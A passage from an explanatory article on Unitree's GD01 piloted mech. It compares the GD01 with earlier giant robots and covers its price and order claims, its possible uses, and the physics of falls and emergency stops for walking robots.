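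The GD01's launch film has a similar gap, since someone outside was probably driving whenever the machine walked. But the GD01 walks far better, and no published account of the film mentions a harness or a power cable.

The Method-2 seems never to have gone on sale. It had already missed its sale date a year before South Korean authorities arrested and indicted Yang in December 2018, though his arrest probably didn't help the project. The charges, which included habitual assault, were unrelated to the robot. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and he appealed, according to Choi's *Chairman Yang Jin-ho of 'Gapjil Assault' Case Appeals Against 7-Year Prison Sentence*. In a separate case over obscene material and company funds, an appeal court confirmed a five-year sentence, according to Asia Economy's *Yang Jin-ho, Convicted for Distributing Obscene Webhard Content, Sentenced to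 5 Years*.

### Why the giants for sale had wheels or tracks

Giant piloted robots were for sale more than a decade before the GD01, but they could not walk. Mikeshouts' *Unitree GD01 Manned Transforming Mech* (2026) notes that the three best-known models, Kuratas, MegaBots and Archax, do not walk.

Kuratas, from the Japanese company Suidobashi Heavy Industry, appeared in 2012. It is about 4 m tall, weighs about 4.5 tonnes and rolls on four wheeled legs, with a diesel engine and hydraulic joints. The company offered it for sale at about $1.35 million. The American company MegaBots built larger machines on tracks for staged fights. Its Eagle Prime, a 12-ton robot with a petrol engine and a crew of two, fought Kuratas in 2017. MegaBots ran out of money two years later and auctioned Eagle Prime online.

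Archax, from Tsubame Industries in Tokyo, is the most relevant of the three because, nearly three years before the GD01, it combined a pilot, a change of posture, a price and a plan to build several copies. It is 4.5 m tall, weighs 3.5 tonnes and runs on batteries. The pilot sits in the chest, watches screens connected to outside cameras, and works the arms and hands with joysticks. Archax stands upright in one mode and lowers itself in another to drive at up to 10 km/h. Tsubame unveiled it in 2023 at 400 million yen, then close to $3 million, and planned a first batch of five.

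Archax would be much harder to put on legs than the GD01. If its legs were half its height and it stood on one of them with the knee bent by 40 degrees, the knee would be 0.38 m in front of the line between hip and ankle. The knee would then have to supply 3,500 × 9.8 × 0.38, or about 13,000 N·m of torque. The same calculation gives about 1,090 N·m for the GD01.

Hydraulic cylinders can supply that much torque, as they do in excavators, but falls are a harder design problem. The energy of a fall depends on the machine's weight and the height of its centre of mass, so a toppling Archax would hit the ground with about 12 times the energy of a toppling GD01. Any early error in the walking controller could destroy the only prototype.

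Legs also use far more energy than wheels. Archax's weight multiplied by its top speed is about 95 kilowatts. Wheels on a hard floor lose perhaps 2 per cent of that, or about 2 kilowatts, to rolling resistance. If Archax walked at that speed as efficiently as Unitree's H1 humanoid, which has a cost of transport between 0.6 and 1.2, it would need 57 to 114 kilowatts. Wheels also let it stand still without using energy to stay upright.

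Wheels work almost as well as legs in shows and staged fights, because the floor is flat and the audience mostly watches the arms. Wheels are a poor choice for stairs and rubble, where Unitree says the GD01 will be useful.

### Other machines from 2025 and 2026

Kawasaki Heavy Industries presented Corleo, a four-legged vehicle, in April 2025 at the World Exposition in Osaka. The rider sits on top, as on a horse, and steers by shifting their weight. A small hydrogen-fuelled engine generates electricity for the motors in the legs. The exhibit was a concept model, and the film of Corleo bounding over mountains was computer animation. Kawasaki first spoke of a product for 2050, but later brought the target forward to 2035 and said it hoped Corleo would carry people at the 2030 exposition in Riyadh.

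Corleo has an easier balance problem than the GD01 because it always uses four legs, and its rider always faces forward. It is also at an earlier stage, since Kawasaki has only set a date nine years away, while Unitree already has a walking machine and has set a price.

Sun Shiqian, a Chinese artist who builds robotic installations, showed two mechas made from cars at a science-fiction convention in 2026. He told 吴 and 张 that Unitree's arrival would make investors take the field more seriously. But he expects the useful large mechas to have four wheels or four legs and to work in earthquake and disaster relief, and he is developing such machines himself. For most heavy jobs, physics favors four wheels or legs over two legs. Two legs take up less ground, which helps in a narrow passage, but a 2.7 m machine still won't fit through an ordinary door.

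### What changed between the HUBO FX-1 and the GD01

Kim and colleagues published enough about the HUBO FX-1 to show how a two-legged carrier worked before learned controllers. Its program planned the movement of the body in advance, using the inverted-pendulum model. If the centre of mass is at position y and has acceleration a in the same direction, the centre of pressure under the feet is at

p = y − (l/g)a

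where l is the length of the pendulum and g is gravitational acceleration. The engineers chose p first, placing it under the left foot, then under the right, and so on. The program then worked backward to find a path for the body that would produce those pressures.

The body has to start moving before the pressure shifts, just as a person leans to the left before lifting the right foot. The program therefore needed the coming steps as input. It weighted each future position of p by a factor that shrank about 2.7 times for every √(l/g) seconds ahead. That time is about 0.3 seconds for the HUBO FX-1, so a foot placement one second away hardly affected the present movement.

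A passenger raises the shared centre of mass and so changes l, which was 0.73 m with a 20 kg load and 0.85 m with 60 kg. In 2007 the team had tuned the robot by trial and error for an 81 kg passenger, and it walked worse with anyone much lighter or heavier. In the 2011 version, force sensors in the feet weighed the passenger, and the program adjusted the planned movement and the strength of its corrections.

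Kim and colleagues compared this version with settings that ignored the load, testing both with loads of 20, 40 and 60 kg on an ordinary room floor. With 60 kg aboard, the typical sideways error in the centre of pressure fell from 56 to 36 mm, and the typical sideways tilt fell from 1.35 to 0.89 degrees. They attributed the remaining error partly to the shaking load, the impact of each footstep and the simplicity of the pendulum model.

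Engineers can train a learned controller, which the GD01 probably has, on all three of those disturbances in simulation instead of writing an equation for each. Such a controller can also make the robot take a different step when something goes wrong, whereas the HUBO FX-1 took planned steps of 25 cm, one per second, and corrected them as it walked. The HUBO FX-1 already sent new joint positions to its motors 100 times a second, twice the rate of the learned G1 controller described earlier, so faster electronics don't explain the difference.

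The earlier machines balanced dynamically, but they kept their errors small by walking very slowly. With a 60 kg load at 0.25 metres per second, the HUBO FX-1's capture point was on average only about 7 cm ahead of its centre of mass. That is within the length of a foot, so the robot could often stop without taking another step. At 5 km/h, the GD01's capture point is 53 cm ahead of its centre of mass, well beyond its foot.

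The HUBO FX-1's knee had a strain-wave gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1, which made it much stiffer on impact than the low-ratio joints of Unitree's smaller robots. Kim and colleagues calculated that the knee needed 544 N·m of torque with a full load, which left little margin below the 647 N·m that the gearbox could briefly withstand.

Scaling the 544 N·m figure up for the GD01's greater weight and height gives 544 × (500/280) × (2.7/1.99), or about 1,320 N·m. This is an independent check on the GD01 estimates, and it falls between the 1,090 N·m estimated for standing on one bent leg and the 1,600 N·m estimated for walking on it.

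Waseda, Toyota and KAIST built research or exhibition machines, and Hankook Mirae had to develop nearly everything for a single giant robot, the Method-2. Unitree already makes motors, gearboxes and control software for thousands of smaller robots, which is probably a large part of why it can price the GD01 at $574,000, about a fourteenth of the price planned for the Method-2.

### How much of the claim holds

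In the table, "change of posture" means a switch between two ways of moving. The GD01's entries are based on what Unitree has shown in public.

| Machine | Carries a person | Walks on two legs | Balances dynamically | Changes posture | Offered for sale | Made in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking Truck, 1960s | Yes | No, four | Through its operator | No | No | No |
| WL-16, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
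| i-foot, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at low speed | Only to board | No | No |
| HUBO FX-1, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at low speed | No | No | No |
| Kuratas, 2012 | Yes | No, wheels | Not needed | No | Yes | No |
| Method-2, 2016 | Yes | A few steps in a harness | Not shown | No | Promised for 2017 | No |
| Prosthesis, 2017 | Yes | No, four | Through its pilot | No | Training only | No |
| Eagle Prime, 2017 | Yes | No, tracks | Not needed | No | Second-hand | No |
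| Archax, 2023 | Yes | No, wheels | Not needed | Yes, on wheels | Yes | Five planned |
| Corleo, 2025 | Planned | No, four | Planned | No | Planned for 2035 | No |
| GD01, 2026 | Yes, standing still | Yes | Yes, on flat ground | Yes, with nobody aboard | Yes | Not yet |

By 2004, Waseda had built a two-legged robot that could carry a passenger and balance dynamically. Waseda tested it with a living person, whereas the figure in the GD01's seat during the filmed walk was probably a dummy. The i-foot could climb stairs, which Unitree has not yet shown the GD01 doing.

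Christian writes that most earlier mecha suits were closer to animatronic statues or took the shortcut of using four legs. This fairly describes the Method-2 and Prosthesis, but it leaves out the Japanese and Korean carriers. Unitree could reply that a seat on legs is not a mecha. If a mecha must have arms and a human shape, the Method-2 is the only two-legged predecessor in the table, and its makers never showed it walking freely. By that definition, there is a good case that the GD01 is the first working mecha.

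The GD01's most original feature is its ability to switch between walking on two legs and on four. No earlier machine in the table does this, although Archax changes shape on wheels. Unitree has filmed the four-legged walk only with an empty cabin, and Mikeshouts suspects that this mode may not be meant for a seated pilot. If so, the GD01 is meant to carry a pilot only when walking on two legs, which is less than the launch post implies.

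Kuratas and Archax, two earlier piloted giant robots, were also priced and offered for sale. The GD01 seems to be the first that both has a published price and can walk on two legs without a harness.

The claim of series production is the weakest. Cheng and Campbell both report that Unitree describes the GD01 as "mass-produced". But the newspaper 大河报 reported that staff at the Hangzhou trade fair in September said Unitree had not yet sold one. Even "production-ready" is premature while Unitree still expects to change the design. Wang said at the same fair that other companies would launch similar machines within a few years even if Unitree did not. If one of them delivers a fixed design to several customers before Unitree does, it will have the better claim to this part of the title.

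## Price, orders and possible uses

On 12 May 2026, Unitree gave the GD01 a starting price of 3.9 million yuan in China and $650,000 in its English announcement. At the exchange rate CnTechPost quoted that day, 6.7934 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price came to $574,090, so the English price was about 13 per cent higher.

Unitree has not explained the difference. The price of 3.9 million yuan is exactly six times the $650,000 price, so the company may have converted at a round rate of 6 yuan to the dollar, which would protect it if the dollar fell. It may also expect foreign customers to cost more to serve. Tax probably widens the gap. Chinese list prices normally include 13 per cent value-added tax, which exporters can usually reclaim. If the GD01's Chinese price includes it, a Chinese buyer pays about $508,000 before tax, and the $650,000 price is 28 per cent higher.

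Some outlets treated the two prices as equivalent. Cheng gives $650,000 as the equivalent of 3.9 million yuan. *How Much Does the Unitree GD01 Mecha Robot Cost?* (Pow, 2026) wrongly calls the dollar figure a rounding by the media. Unitree gave that figure itself, in a post on X and in a notice on the Zhejiang government site.

Both figures are starting prices, and Unitree's marketing department described the Chinese one as preliminary. Pow found no published terms for delivery, training, warranty or spare parts. The same article's sample budget for an American buyer adds $73,000 for freight, brokerage and setup, based on planning assumptions rather than quotes. The owner would also need a bay with a high ceiling and a level floor to store the machine, and probably a forklift or crane to load it for transport.

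Pow also lists July prices from Unitree's online shop. The R1, a small humanoid, started at $4,900, the G1 at $13,500 and the full-size H2 at $29,900. The H2 Plus cost $100,000. The GD01 costs more than 40 times as much as a basic G1 but is also 12 times as heavy.

| Robot | Price | Weight | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, basic version | $13,500 | 35 kg | $390 |
| H2 Plus | $100,000 | 70 kg | $1,430 |
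| GD01, Chinese price | $574,000 | 420 kg | $1,370 |

Per kilogram, the GD01 costs about as much as the H2 Plus. Sun Shiqian, an artist who builds mechas from cars, told Wu and Zhang that 3.9 million yuan was not a high price because the machine was pioneering and valuable for research and development. That reasoning will appeal more to investors and other developers than to customers who need a job done.

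### Orders, sales and deliveries

The day after the launch, Wang told Xinhua that customers had already placed orders. Xinhua's *Unitree secures orders after sensational debut of manned mecha* (2026) repeats the claim in English. Neither this article nor 朱's Chinese one gives the number of orders, the buyers' names or the size of any deposit. Later reports make the claim look weaker.

| Date in 2026 | What the source reports | Source |
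|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Customers ordered on the first day, and Unitree is still developing the machine | 朱, quoting Wang |
| May | The GD01 is not on Unitree's website, and its release date is unclear | heise online |
| 16 May | Unitree has told the magazine WIRED that the GD01 is a real product and available to buy | Circuit Digest |
| 21 July | The GD01 is not in Unitree's standard dollar shop | Pow |
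| 27 July | The GD01 is a "prototype" | China Daily |
| 23–27 September | Many visitors to the Hangzhou trade fair asked the price, but Unitree has not sold a single machine | 大河报, quoting staff at the fair |

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports of a delivery or a named buyer.

An order, a sale and a delivery are different stages of a purchase. An order can be anything from a refundable reservation to a signed contract. A sale normally means that both sides are committed and the buyer has paid or owes the price. Delivery is when the buyer receives the machine, and under Chinese accounting rules the seller can usually record the revenue then.

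Unitree's humanoid totals for 2025 depend on whether robots are counted when built or when delivered. The company's figure of more than 5,500 includes only robots that reached end customers, according to Fast Company. Its factory finished more than 6,500, so about a thousand were in stock, in transit or in use by Unitree itself.

Wang's statement in May and the staff's in September can therefore both be true. The first customers may have reserved a machine that Unitree had not finished developing, and the staff may have counted only completed sales. Some customers may also have cancelled. The two statements are harder to reconcile if Wang meant firm contracts, because most people would call a signed contract for a 3.9 million yuan machine a sale, even before delivery.

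The orders were most likely reservations or expressions of interest. Wang had a good reason to mention orders the day after a launch. The staff at the trade fair may not have known about every contract, but they had no obvious reason to understate their employer's success.

In November, Unitree was more precise about a cheaper product, the UNI-DOGGIE, a robot dog for collectors that costs 43,900 yuan. The company told the Global Times that it had received orders for 1,000 units on launch day (*Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan*, 2026). Those orders are worth about as much as 11 GD01s. Unitree publishes such numbers when they are large, so it probably had only a few orders for the GD01.

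Unitree's accounts may not settle the matter either. The company's prospectus gives its 2025 revenue as 1.699 billion yuan, slightly below the 1.708 billion in earlier reports. At the starting price, a hundred GD01s would add a noticeable 23 per cent to that, but one would add only 0.2 per cent, too little to need a separate entry.

### What "production-ready" would require

Series production can mean only a few dozen machines a year, as it may for a builder of large specialised vehicles, but every machine has to match the same drawings. The maker first has to settle the design, because a change to one joint can alter the weight, the wiring and the training of the controller. It then needs assembly tools, suppliers who can deliver identical parts, and a test that every finished machine has to pass.

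A buyer also needs a manual, pilot training, spare parts and someone to do repairs. Because the machine carries a person, the builder should know how long the joints last and what happens when one fails. Engineers usually find this out by running several machines until parts wear out, which takes months.

Unitree does all this for its smaller robots. On 12 August it announced that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). The G1 alone had passed 11,000 by June. Customers can buy some of Unitree's robots online, and in April the company opened its own shop in Wangfujing, a Beijing shopping district.

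There is no public evidence that the GD01 has reached this stage. Unitree may have finished more of this work since May, but it has not published a final specification or a delivery date.

吴 and 张 wrote on 18 May, six days after the launch, that the GD01 was already starting to have an impact in tourism, specialised work and research. They did not name a place where anyone was using it. The claim probably describes the markets Unitree hoped to enter.

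Unitree could still sell a GD01 before it is ready for series production. A theme park or a wealthy collector might accept a hand-built machine if Unitree sent engineers to look after it. Such a sale wouldn't show that Unitree could make 50 GD01s.

### A launch in the middle of a share sale

The GD01 appeared while Unitree was trying to list its shares in Shanghai. The company had applied on 20 March, and Gasgoo's *Xiaozhi Weekly News* (2026) reported in early July that the securities regulator had approved the listing.

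Unitree had grown quickly before that. According to the prospectus, revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 1.699 billion in 2025, and an adjusted loss of 18 million yuan became an adjusted profit of 591 million. Over the same period, the gross margin on the main business, which is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making the product, rose from 44 to 60 per cent.

Growth had slowed by the launch. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 68 per cent higher than a year earlier, but adjusted profit fell by 53 per cent because expenses grew faster. Unitree warns in the prospectus that enthusiasm for the industry is easing, and that weaker demand for rented robots could lead to price cuts. A company in that position has good reasons to seek attention and new markets.

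Machinery analysts thought the GD01 was probably meant to interest investors while Unitree explored engineering uses. CnTechPost's *Why Unitree is selling a $574,200 Transformer-like mech* (2026) repeats this view, which the Chinese business outlet 21jingji first published, and also calls the machine a possible "promotional calling card". Early investor Zhao Nan made much the same point in friendlier terms, describing the mecha to Hu as a showcase for Unitree's technology.

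Unitree's shares began trading on Wednesday 19 August and rose 460 per cent that day, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Unitree had raised about $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion, and its value reached $66 billion after trading opened. The share price fell about 19 per cent on Thursday and another 2 per cent on Friday. Large first-day gains are common in China, where regulators tend to keep offer prices low.

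On 24 September, during the Hangzhou fair, Unitree's shares closed at 488 yuan, according to 东方财富网. They were trading at more than three times the offer price of 150.80 yuan, but about 42 per cent below their level after an earlier 460 per cent rise. At the closing price, the company was worth 197.4 billion yuan.

It is unclear how much the GD01 contributed to this. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes Unitree's fame mainly to its humanoids' performances on state television and does not mention the GD01. Unitree planned to spend the new money on four projects: AI models, robot hardware, new products and a factory. None has the GD01 in its title. However, the GD01 did put Wang on the cover of TIME less than a month before trading began. Even if Unitree never sold one, a few hundred thousand dollars for a prototype would be cheap for that much publicity.

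Sales matter more now that the company is public. 中财网's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of 670 million yuan, almost 70 per cent more than a year earlier, with profit under pressure. At the starting price, Unitree would have to sell about 17 GD01s in a quarter to raise that revenue by 10 per cent.

### Could the price fall as it did for robot dogs?

Unitree has a record of bringing down the price of its robots. *SemiAnalysis深度研报*, 龙's Chinese summary and translation of the report by Knuhtsen and colleagues, lists the prices of its robot dogs. The Laikago cost $45,000 in 2018 and the A1 cost $15,000 in 2020. The Go1 followed in 2021 from $2,700, and the current Go2 starts at $1,600 to $2,800, depending on the version and region. The Go2's starting price is 94 to 96 per cent lower than the Laikago's price.

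The price fell less for customers who want comparable features. Laboratories bought the early dogs to program them, and IEEE Spectrum lists programming access as a feature of the $8,500 Edu version of the Go1. That price is 81 per cent lower than the Laikago's, which is still a large drop in three years.

Humanoid prices have also fallen. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the pre-tax price of a G1 dropped from over $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months, and that some customers paid less than $20,000. These figures seem to refer to better-equipped versions, since the basic G1 went on sale at about $16,000 and had fallen to $13,500 by July. The R1 cost $5,900 when heise's *Affordable humanoid robot* described it, and $4,900 in July.

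Unitree cut its prices without selling at a loss. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts of a G1 cost $8,976, which leaves a gross margin of 67 per cent at a price of $27,300. Actuators make up 50 to 70 per cent of a humanoid's parts cost. Unitree makes its own motors for 30 to 40 per cent of what Western equivalents cost, and it can spread their design cost over thousands of robots.

Volume is the difficulty for the GD01. In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If the fall is 15 per cent, the nth machine costs

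C = C₁ × 0.85^(log₂ n)

where C₁ is the cost of the first. The 19th machine then costs about half as much as the first. To bring the cost down to a tenth, Unitree would have to build about 18,000 GD01s, as many as all the humanoids it had made by August. The 15 per cent is an assumption, but a more generous figure would not help much if customers bought only a handful of machines.

The cost of parts also limits how far the price could fall. The G1's parts cost about $256 per kilogram of robot. At the same rate, the parts of a 420 kg GD01 would cost about $108,000. If Unitree kept its 2025 gross margin of 60 per cent, it would charge about $270,000, a little less than half the current Chinese price.

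This is only a rough guide, because large motors and titanium limbs may cost more per kilogram than the G1's parts, especially in small numbers, while a metal cage costs less than the same weight of electronics. But at the G1's cost per kilogram, a price cut of 95 per cent, to under $30,000, would leave the price too low to cover the parts. The early robot dogs became cheaper partly because Unitree designed smaller and simpler ones, but a mecha cannot shrink much if it has to hold a person.

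Song Wei, who heads the secretariat of Zhejiang's robot industry association, thinks the GD01 may also find its uses the way the robot dogs did. He told Xinhua that Unitree could solve the technical problems first, put a product on sale, and then learn from customers what it was useful for. He called such machines "intermediate products" that earn money and attract talent while the industry works towards fully autonomous humanoids.

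Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a similar pattern at the drone maker DJI. Its Phantom 1 of 2013 had no built-in camera and flew for only ten minutes, but it cost $679, about half the price of a drone that hobbyists assembled themselves. Researchers and hobbyists bought it, and those sales funded better models.

The Phantom replaced something more expensive, and the first robot dogs were cheap enough for a well-funded laboratory to buy. The GD01 has neither advantage, since existing machines are cheaper for most physical jobs and its price of 3.9 million yuan is beyond most research budgets. 吴 and 张 quote analysts who expect the cost to fall as production grows, but production will grow only if enough customers first buy at the high price.

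### Shows, films and collectors

Entertainment is the easiest market to enter. Zhou Di, a senior engineer at China's science ministry, told Hu the robot could be used in theme parks, tourist attractions, exhibition halls and film sets. He also mentioned wealthy mecha enthusiasts. Unitree's staff at the Hangzhou fair suggested tourism shows and specialised work, according to 东方财富网.

In these settings, the robot only has to attract an audience, so it doesn't need to outperform other machines. It can walk on a flat floor with engineers nearby, and with no one in the seat if a passenger would be at risk. An hour of walking per charge is enough for a day of short performances.

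A busy park could afford the GD01. Spread over five years of 300 days each, 3.9 million yuan comes to 2,600 yuan a day. At 14 shows a day, the rate Toyota's robots kept up at the 2005 exposition, that is about 186 yuan a show. The park would also pay for staff, repairs and insurance, which could easily exceed the purchase price. The GD01 would have to last for 21,000 shows, and Unitree has published no endurance tests.

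A film crew would use a GD01 for a few weeks, so renting makes more sense than buying. A real machine gives actors something to climb on and react to, but computer animation can make a mecha run, jump and fight, which the GD01 has not done. Collectors would demand the least of the machine, since they may hardly run it. But there are few collectors, and they could instead choose one of the giant wheeled robots that other companies have offered.

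Research accounts for most of Unitree's humanoid sales, and a GD01 would let a laboratory study how very heavy robots walk. But the same money would buy 42 basic G1s, which are easier to repair and safer to knock over. Pow names controlled demonstrations, research, film, exhibitions and private collections with technical staff as the strongest uses, and nearly all of these need only a few machines worldwide.

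### Transport and hazardous work

The GD01 is poorly suited to everyday transport, although Unitree calls it a civilian vehicle. It carries one person at about 5 km/h, the speed of a brisk walk, and costs as much as several cars. Zhou told Hu that the price alone made daily use fairly unlikely, and a Beijing lawyer in the same article expects the machine to stay in closed or special settings. It could in principle help someone who cannot walk, but the rider has to climb its leg to board.

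Some sources propose jobs that are too heavy for the GD01. CnTechPost mentions mining and heavy engineering, but it mistakes the 500 kg total weight for the payload and gives the height as nearly four metres. The only load the GD01 is known to carry is one pilot, about 80 kg. Fast Company suggests that its successors could work on building sites, in nuclear plants and in collapsed mines, or move massive loads in ports. Those machines would need working hands and far more strength.

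The GD01's seat is a disadvantage in hazardous places. People usually send robots into smoke, radiation or unstable buildings so that no one has to go in, and the GD01's open cage would not protect its pilot from these dangers. An operator could drive it from a safe distance, as someone probably did in the launch film, but the empty seat and cage would then be extra weight.

The GD01 has one advantage over an autonomous robot, which is that its human driver does not need retraining for every new task. An excavator with a driver has the same advantage. Wang said in August that Unitree's robots do need this retraining and are still less efficient than human workers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that at most about 250 Unitree humanoids were in productive pilots or deployments in 2025, less than 5 per cent of the number shipped that year.

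### Clearing a wall with a GD01 or an excavator

Notebookcheck cites Reddit users who pointed out that excavators, forklifts and wheel loaders already do most of the jobs people suggest for the GD01. A fair test of that argument is the job of knocking down the wall in the launch film, assumed to be 50 loose concrete blocks weighing 850 kg in total, and taking the blocks away.

The table compares the GD01 with a small excavator of about 1.8 tonnes and a remote-controlled demolition machine of about half a tonne. The demolition machine is a hydraulic arm on tracks that an operator steers from a few metres away. The figures for the excavator and the demolition machine are rough values typical of their size, not the specifications of particular models.

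| | GD01 | Small excavator | Remote-controlled demolition machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $574,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 | Around $100,000 |
| Load | About 80 kg, in the seat | A few hundred kilograms on the arm, close to the machine | A hydraulic hammer or other tool of about 60 kg |
| Running time | About an hour, by estimate | A working day on one tank | As long as its power cable is connected |
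| Can it break solid concrete? | Not shown | Yes, with a hammer | Yes, with a hammer |
| Can it remove the blocks? | No, its fists cannot grip | Yes | Slowly, with a bucket or grab |

All three could probably push the wall over within seconds. The excavator could then scoop up the blocks in perhaps ten minutes, in about ten loads of 85 kg. The GD01 would need people or another machine to clear them. For the price of one GD01, a builder could buy between 14 and 28 small excavators.

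The demolition machine competes more closely with the GD01 for dangerous work because its operator stays outside the machine. It weighs about as much as the GD01, but it is low, hard to tip over, and often narrow enough for an ordinary doorway. It can also work while standing still, whereas the GD01 uses energy just to stay upright.

Legs also put more pressure on the ground than tracks do. If a GD01's foot is 35 cm long and 15 cm wide, the loaded machine exerts about 93 kilopascals when it stands on one leg. A 1.8-tonne excavator exerts about 32 kilopascals through two tracks that each touch the ground over 120 by 23 cm. The GD01 would therefore be more likely to sink into mud or break through a damaged floor, although it weighs less than a third as much.

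The comparison would change if the wall stood at the top of a rocky path with high steps. An excavator might not be able to get there, while a GD01 might walk up on four limbs. Legs could justify their cost in such a place, but the GD01 has not yet climbed a path like that in public.

### An off-road vehicle among robots

In a September speech, Wang called the GD01 the off-road vehicle among robots, a description that fits that kind of terrain. According to 快科技, he also said that large robots were an unstoppable trend and that developing them did not conflict with developing small ones.

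Off-road work is a clearer purpose than "civilian vehicle". There the GD01 would compete mainly with people on foot, pack animals, helicopters and smaller robots, rather than directly with machines on roads and building sites. Two of Unitree's B2 robot dogs can together carry more than 80 kg of supplies, about the weight of the GD01's pilot. The pair weigh 120 kg, less than a third of the GD01's weight, and if one breaks down the other can go on. The GD01's remaining advantage over the B2s is that it can carry a person.

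Zhou and TechNode both list rescue among the possible uses. The GD01 could help by carrying people over rough ground, though four people with a stretcher can do the same job without a battery. The machine has only one seat, so a rescuer who rides in has to get out before a casualty can ride back. Someone would then have to lift the injured person into the cage, strap them in, and drive the machine remotely. When it walks on four limbs, the passenger would lie back, which may suit some injuries, but they would probably travel head first.

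CnTechPost suggests firefighting in narrow passages that ordinary vehicles can't enter, but a machine 2.7 metres tall is poorly suited to such passages indoors, and Unitree rates its joints for temperatures up to only 55 °C. Outdoor rescue after a landslide or an earthquake is more plausible, because there may be no road left for wheeled vehicles and the robot's height would matter less.

Even there, the four wheels or four legs that Sun Shiqian favours would probably work better. Sun has a stake in this because he is developing such machines, but there are mechanical reasons to agree with him. A machine that always stays on four legs can have a lower body, a wider stance and a seat that faces forward. It doesn't need arms that double as legs, or knees strong enough to carry the whole weight on one side.

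The GD01 also has a four-legged mode, but including the two-legged mode makes the machine heavier and more expensive and requires more motor torque. Standing upright gives the pilot a better view and lets the machine turn in a small space. It also attracts attention, which is very useful for a show. A rescue team would probably prefer a lower machine that could carry a stretcher.

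## Safety, road law and trade restrictions

With its pilot aboard, the GD01 weighs about 500 kg, and its centre of mass is roughly 1.4 m above the ground when it stands upright. If it falls, gravity releases up to

500 × 9.8 × 1.4 ≈ 6,900 joules

A 35 kg G1 with its centre of mass at 0.7 m releases about 240 joules when it falls. The GD01 releases nearly 29 times as much, roughly the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 11 km/h (about 6,900 joules). The impact would be somewhat weaker, because the centre of mass of a machine lying on the ground is still a few tens of centimetres up.

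Almost all of this energy comes from the machine's height. Walking at 5 km/h adds only about 480 joules. A GD01 that stops walking but stays upright therefore keeps more than 90 per cent of the energy, whereas a car loses its energy when it brakes to a halt. To shed the remaining energy safely, the robot has to lower itself by squatting or going down on four limbs.

The impact on the pilot can be roughly estimated by treating the falling machine as a stiff rod 2.7 m long that pivots at the feet. If the pilot's head is 2 m up, it reaches the ground at about 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h), the same speed as after a drop of 2.2 m. If the belts, padding and bending metal slow the head evenly over 20 cm, the deceleration is about 11 times gravity. Over 5 cm, it is about 44 times. Knees that fold or arms that reach the ground first would soften the landing.

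Bystanders have no cage or belts to protect them if the machine falls. It could land on anyone within about 2.7 m of its feet, or further away if its arms were stretched out.

### Stopping a machine that has to balance

On most machines the emergency stop cuts the power. A saw blade coasts to rest, and the brakes on a factory robot's arm clamp shut. Under EN 60204-1, a European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, this is Stop Category 0. In Category 1 the machine comes to a controlled halt before it loses power, and in Category 2 the power stays on after the halt.

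A Category 0 stop would make a walking robot fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. Unlike ordinary machines, which are safe when passive, a two-legged robot is safe only while its sensors, computer and motors keep it balanced.

Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) tells developers to hang the Go1, a robot dog weighing about 12 kg, from a protective frame before they use the emergency power cut, because otherwise it will drop to the ground. Hanging a GD01 in the same way would require a crane.

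The designers could make the electronics short-circuit the motor coils when power is cut. The moving magnets would then induce currents that resist the rotation, so the legs would fold slowly. The machine would still go down, and it could topple sideways.

To stop a robot made by UBTECH, another Chinese company, the operator first presses a button on the remote control that locks every joint. If that fails, the operator presses a button on the robot's back that cuts the power. Locking the joints works well when a robot is standing still, but a GD01 whose joints locked in mid-stride would fall forward.

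The GD01 needs a controlled stop instead, as smaller humanoids do. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an emergency stop that starts a fallback controller, which keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe posture. The industry has been slow to provide a controlled stop. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade-show audience that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button.

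### How reliable such a stop can be

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 m work area around a G1. When someone broke a light beam or pressed a button, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. The researchers also cut the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

That is a good sign, but 12 trials is a small sample. A stop that failed one time in five would still have a 7 per cent chance of passing all 12.

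A conventional stop meets a much higher standard. In the Siemens design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two heavy switches cut the power, with an estimated rate of one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. The researchers could not calculate a comparable rate for the G1's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned stop on a far larger scale, in simulation. A simulated G1 started from 179,650 moments in recordings of human movement, many of them unlike anything in the controller's training. The controller brought the robot to a stable stand in 96.4 per cent of cases. It succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, but became much less reliable somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

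A taller machine falls more slowly, so the GD01 at 5 km/h is roughly comparable to a G1 at 1 metre per second, and its speed alone should not prevent it from stopping. But its knees probably have much less spare torque than a G1's, and the starting points in the simulation did not include a pilot shifting in the seat.

Long and colleagues also address what the robot should do when it can no longer stop upright. One neural network estimates the chance that the stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both estimates are favourable for several readings in a row. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement without holding a position, and goes down.

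Something similar would make sense for the GD01, since trying to force the machine to stay upright can end in a harder fall. But the priority would have to be protecting the pilot, rather than the expensive parts as in an unpiloted robot. Landing on its arms and back would protect the pilot better than landing on its face, even if it broke both arms.

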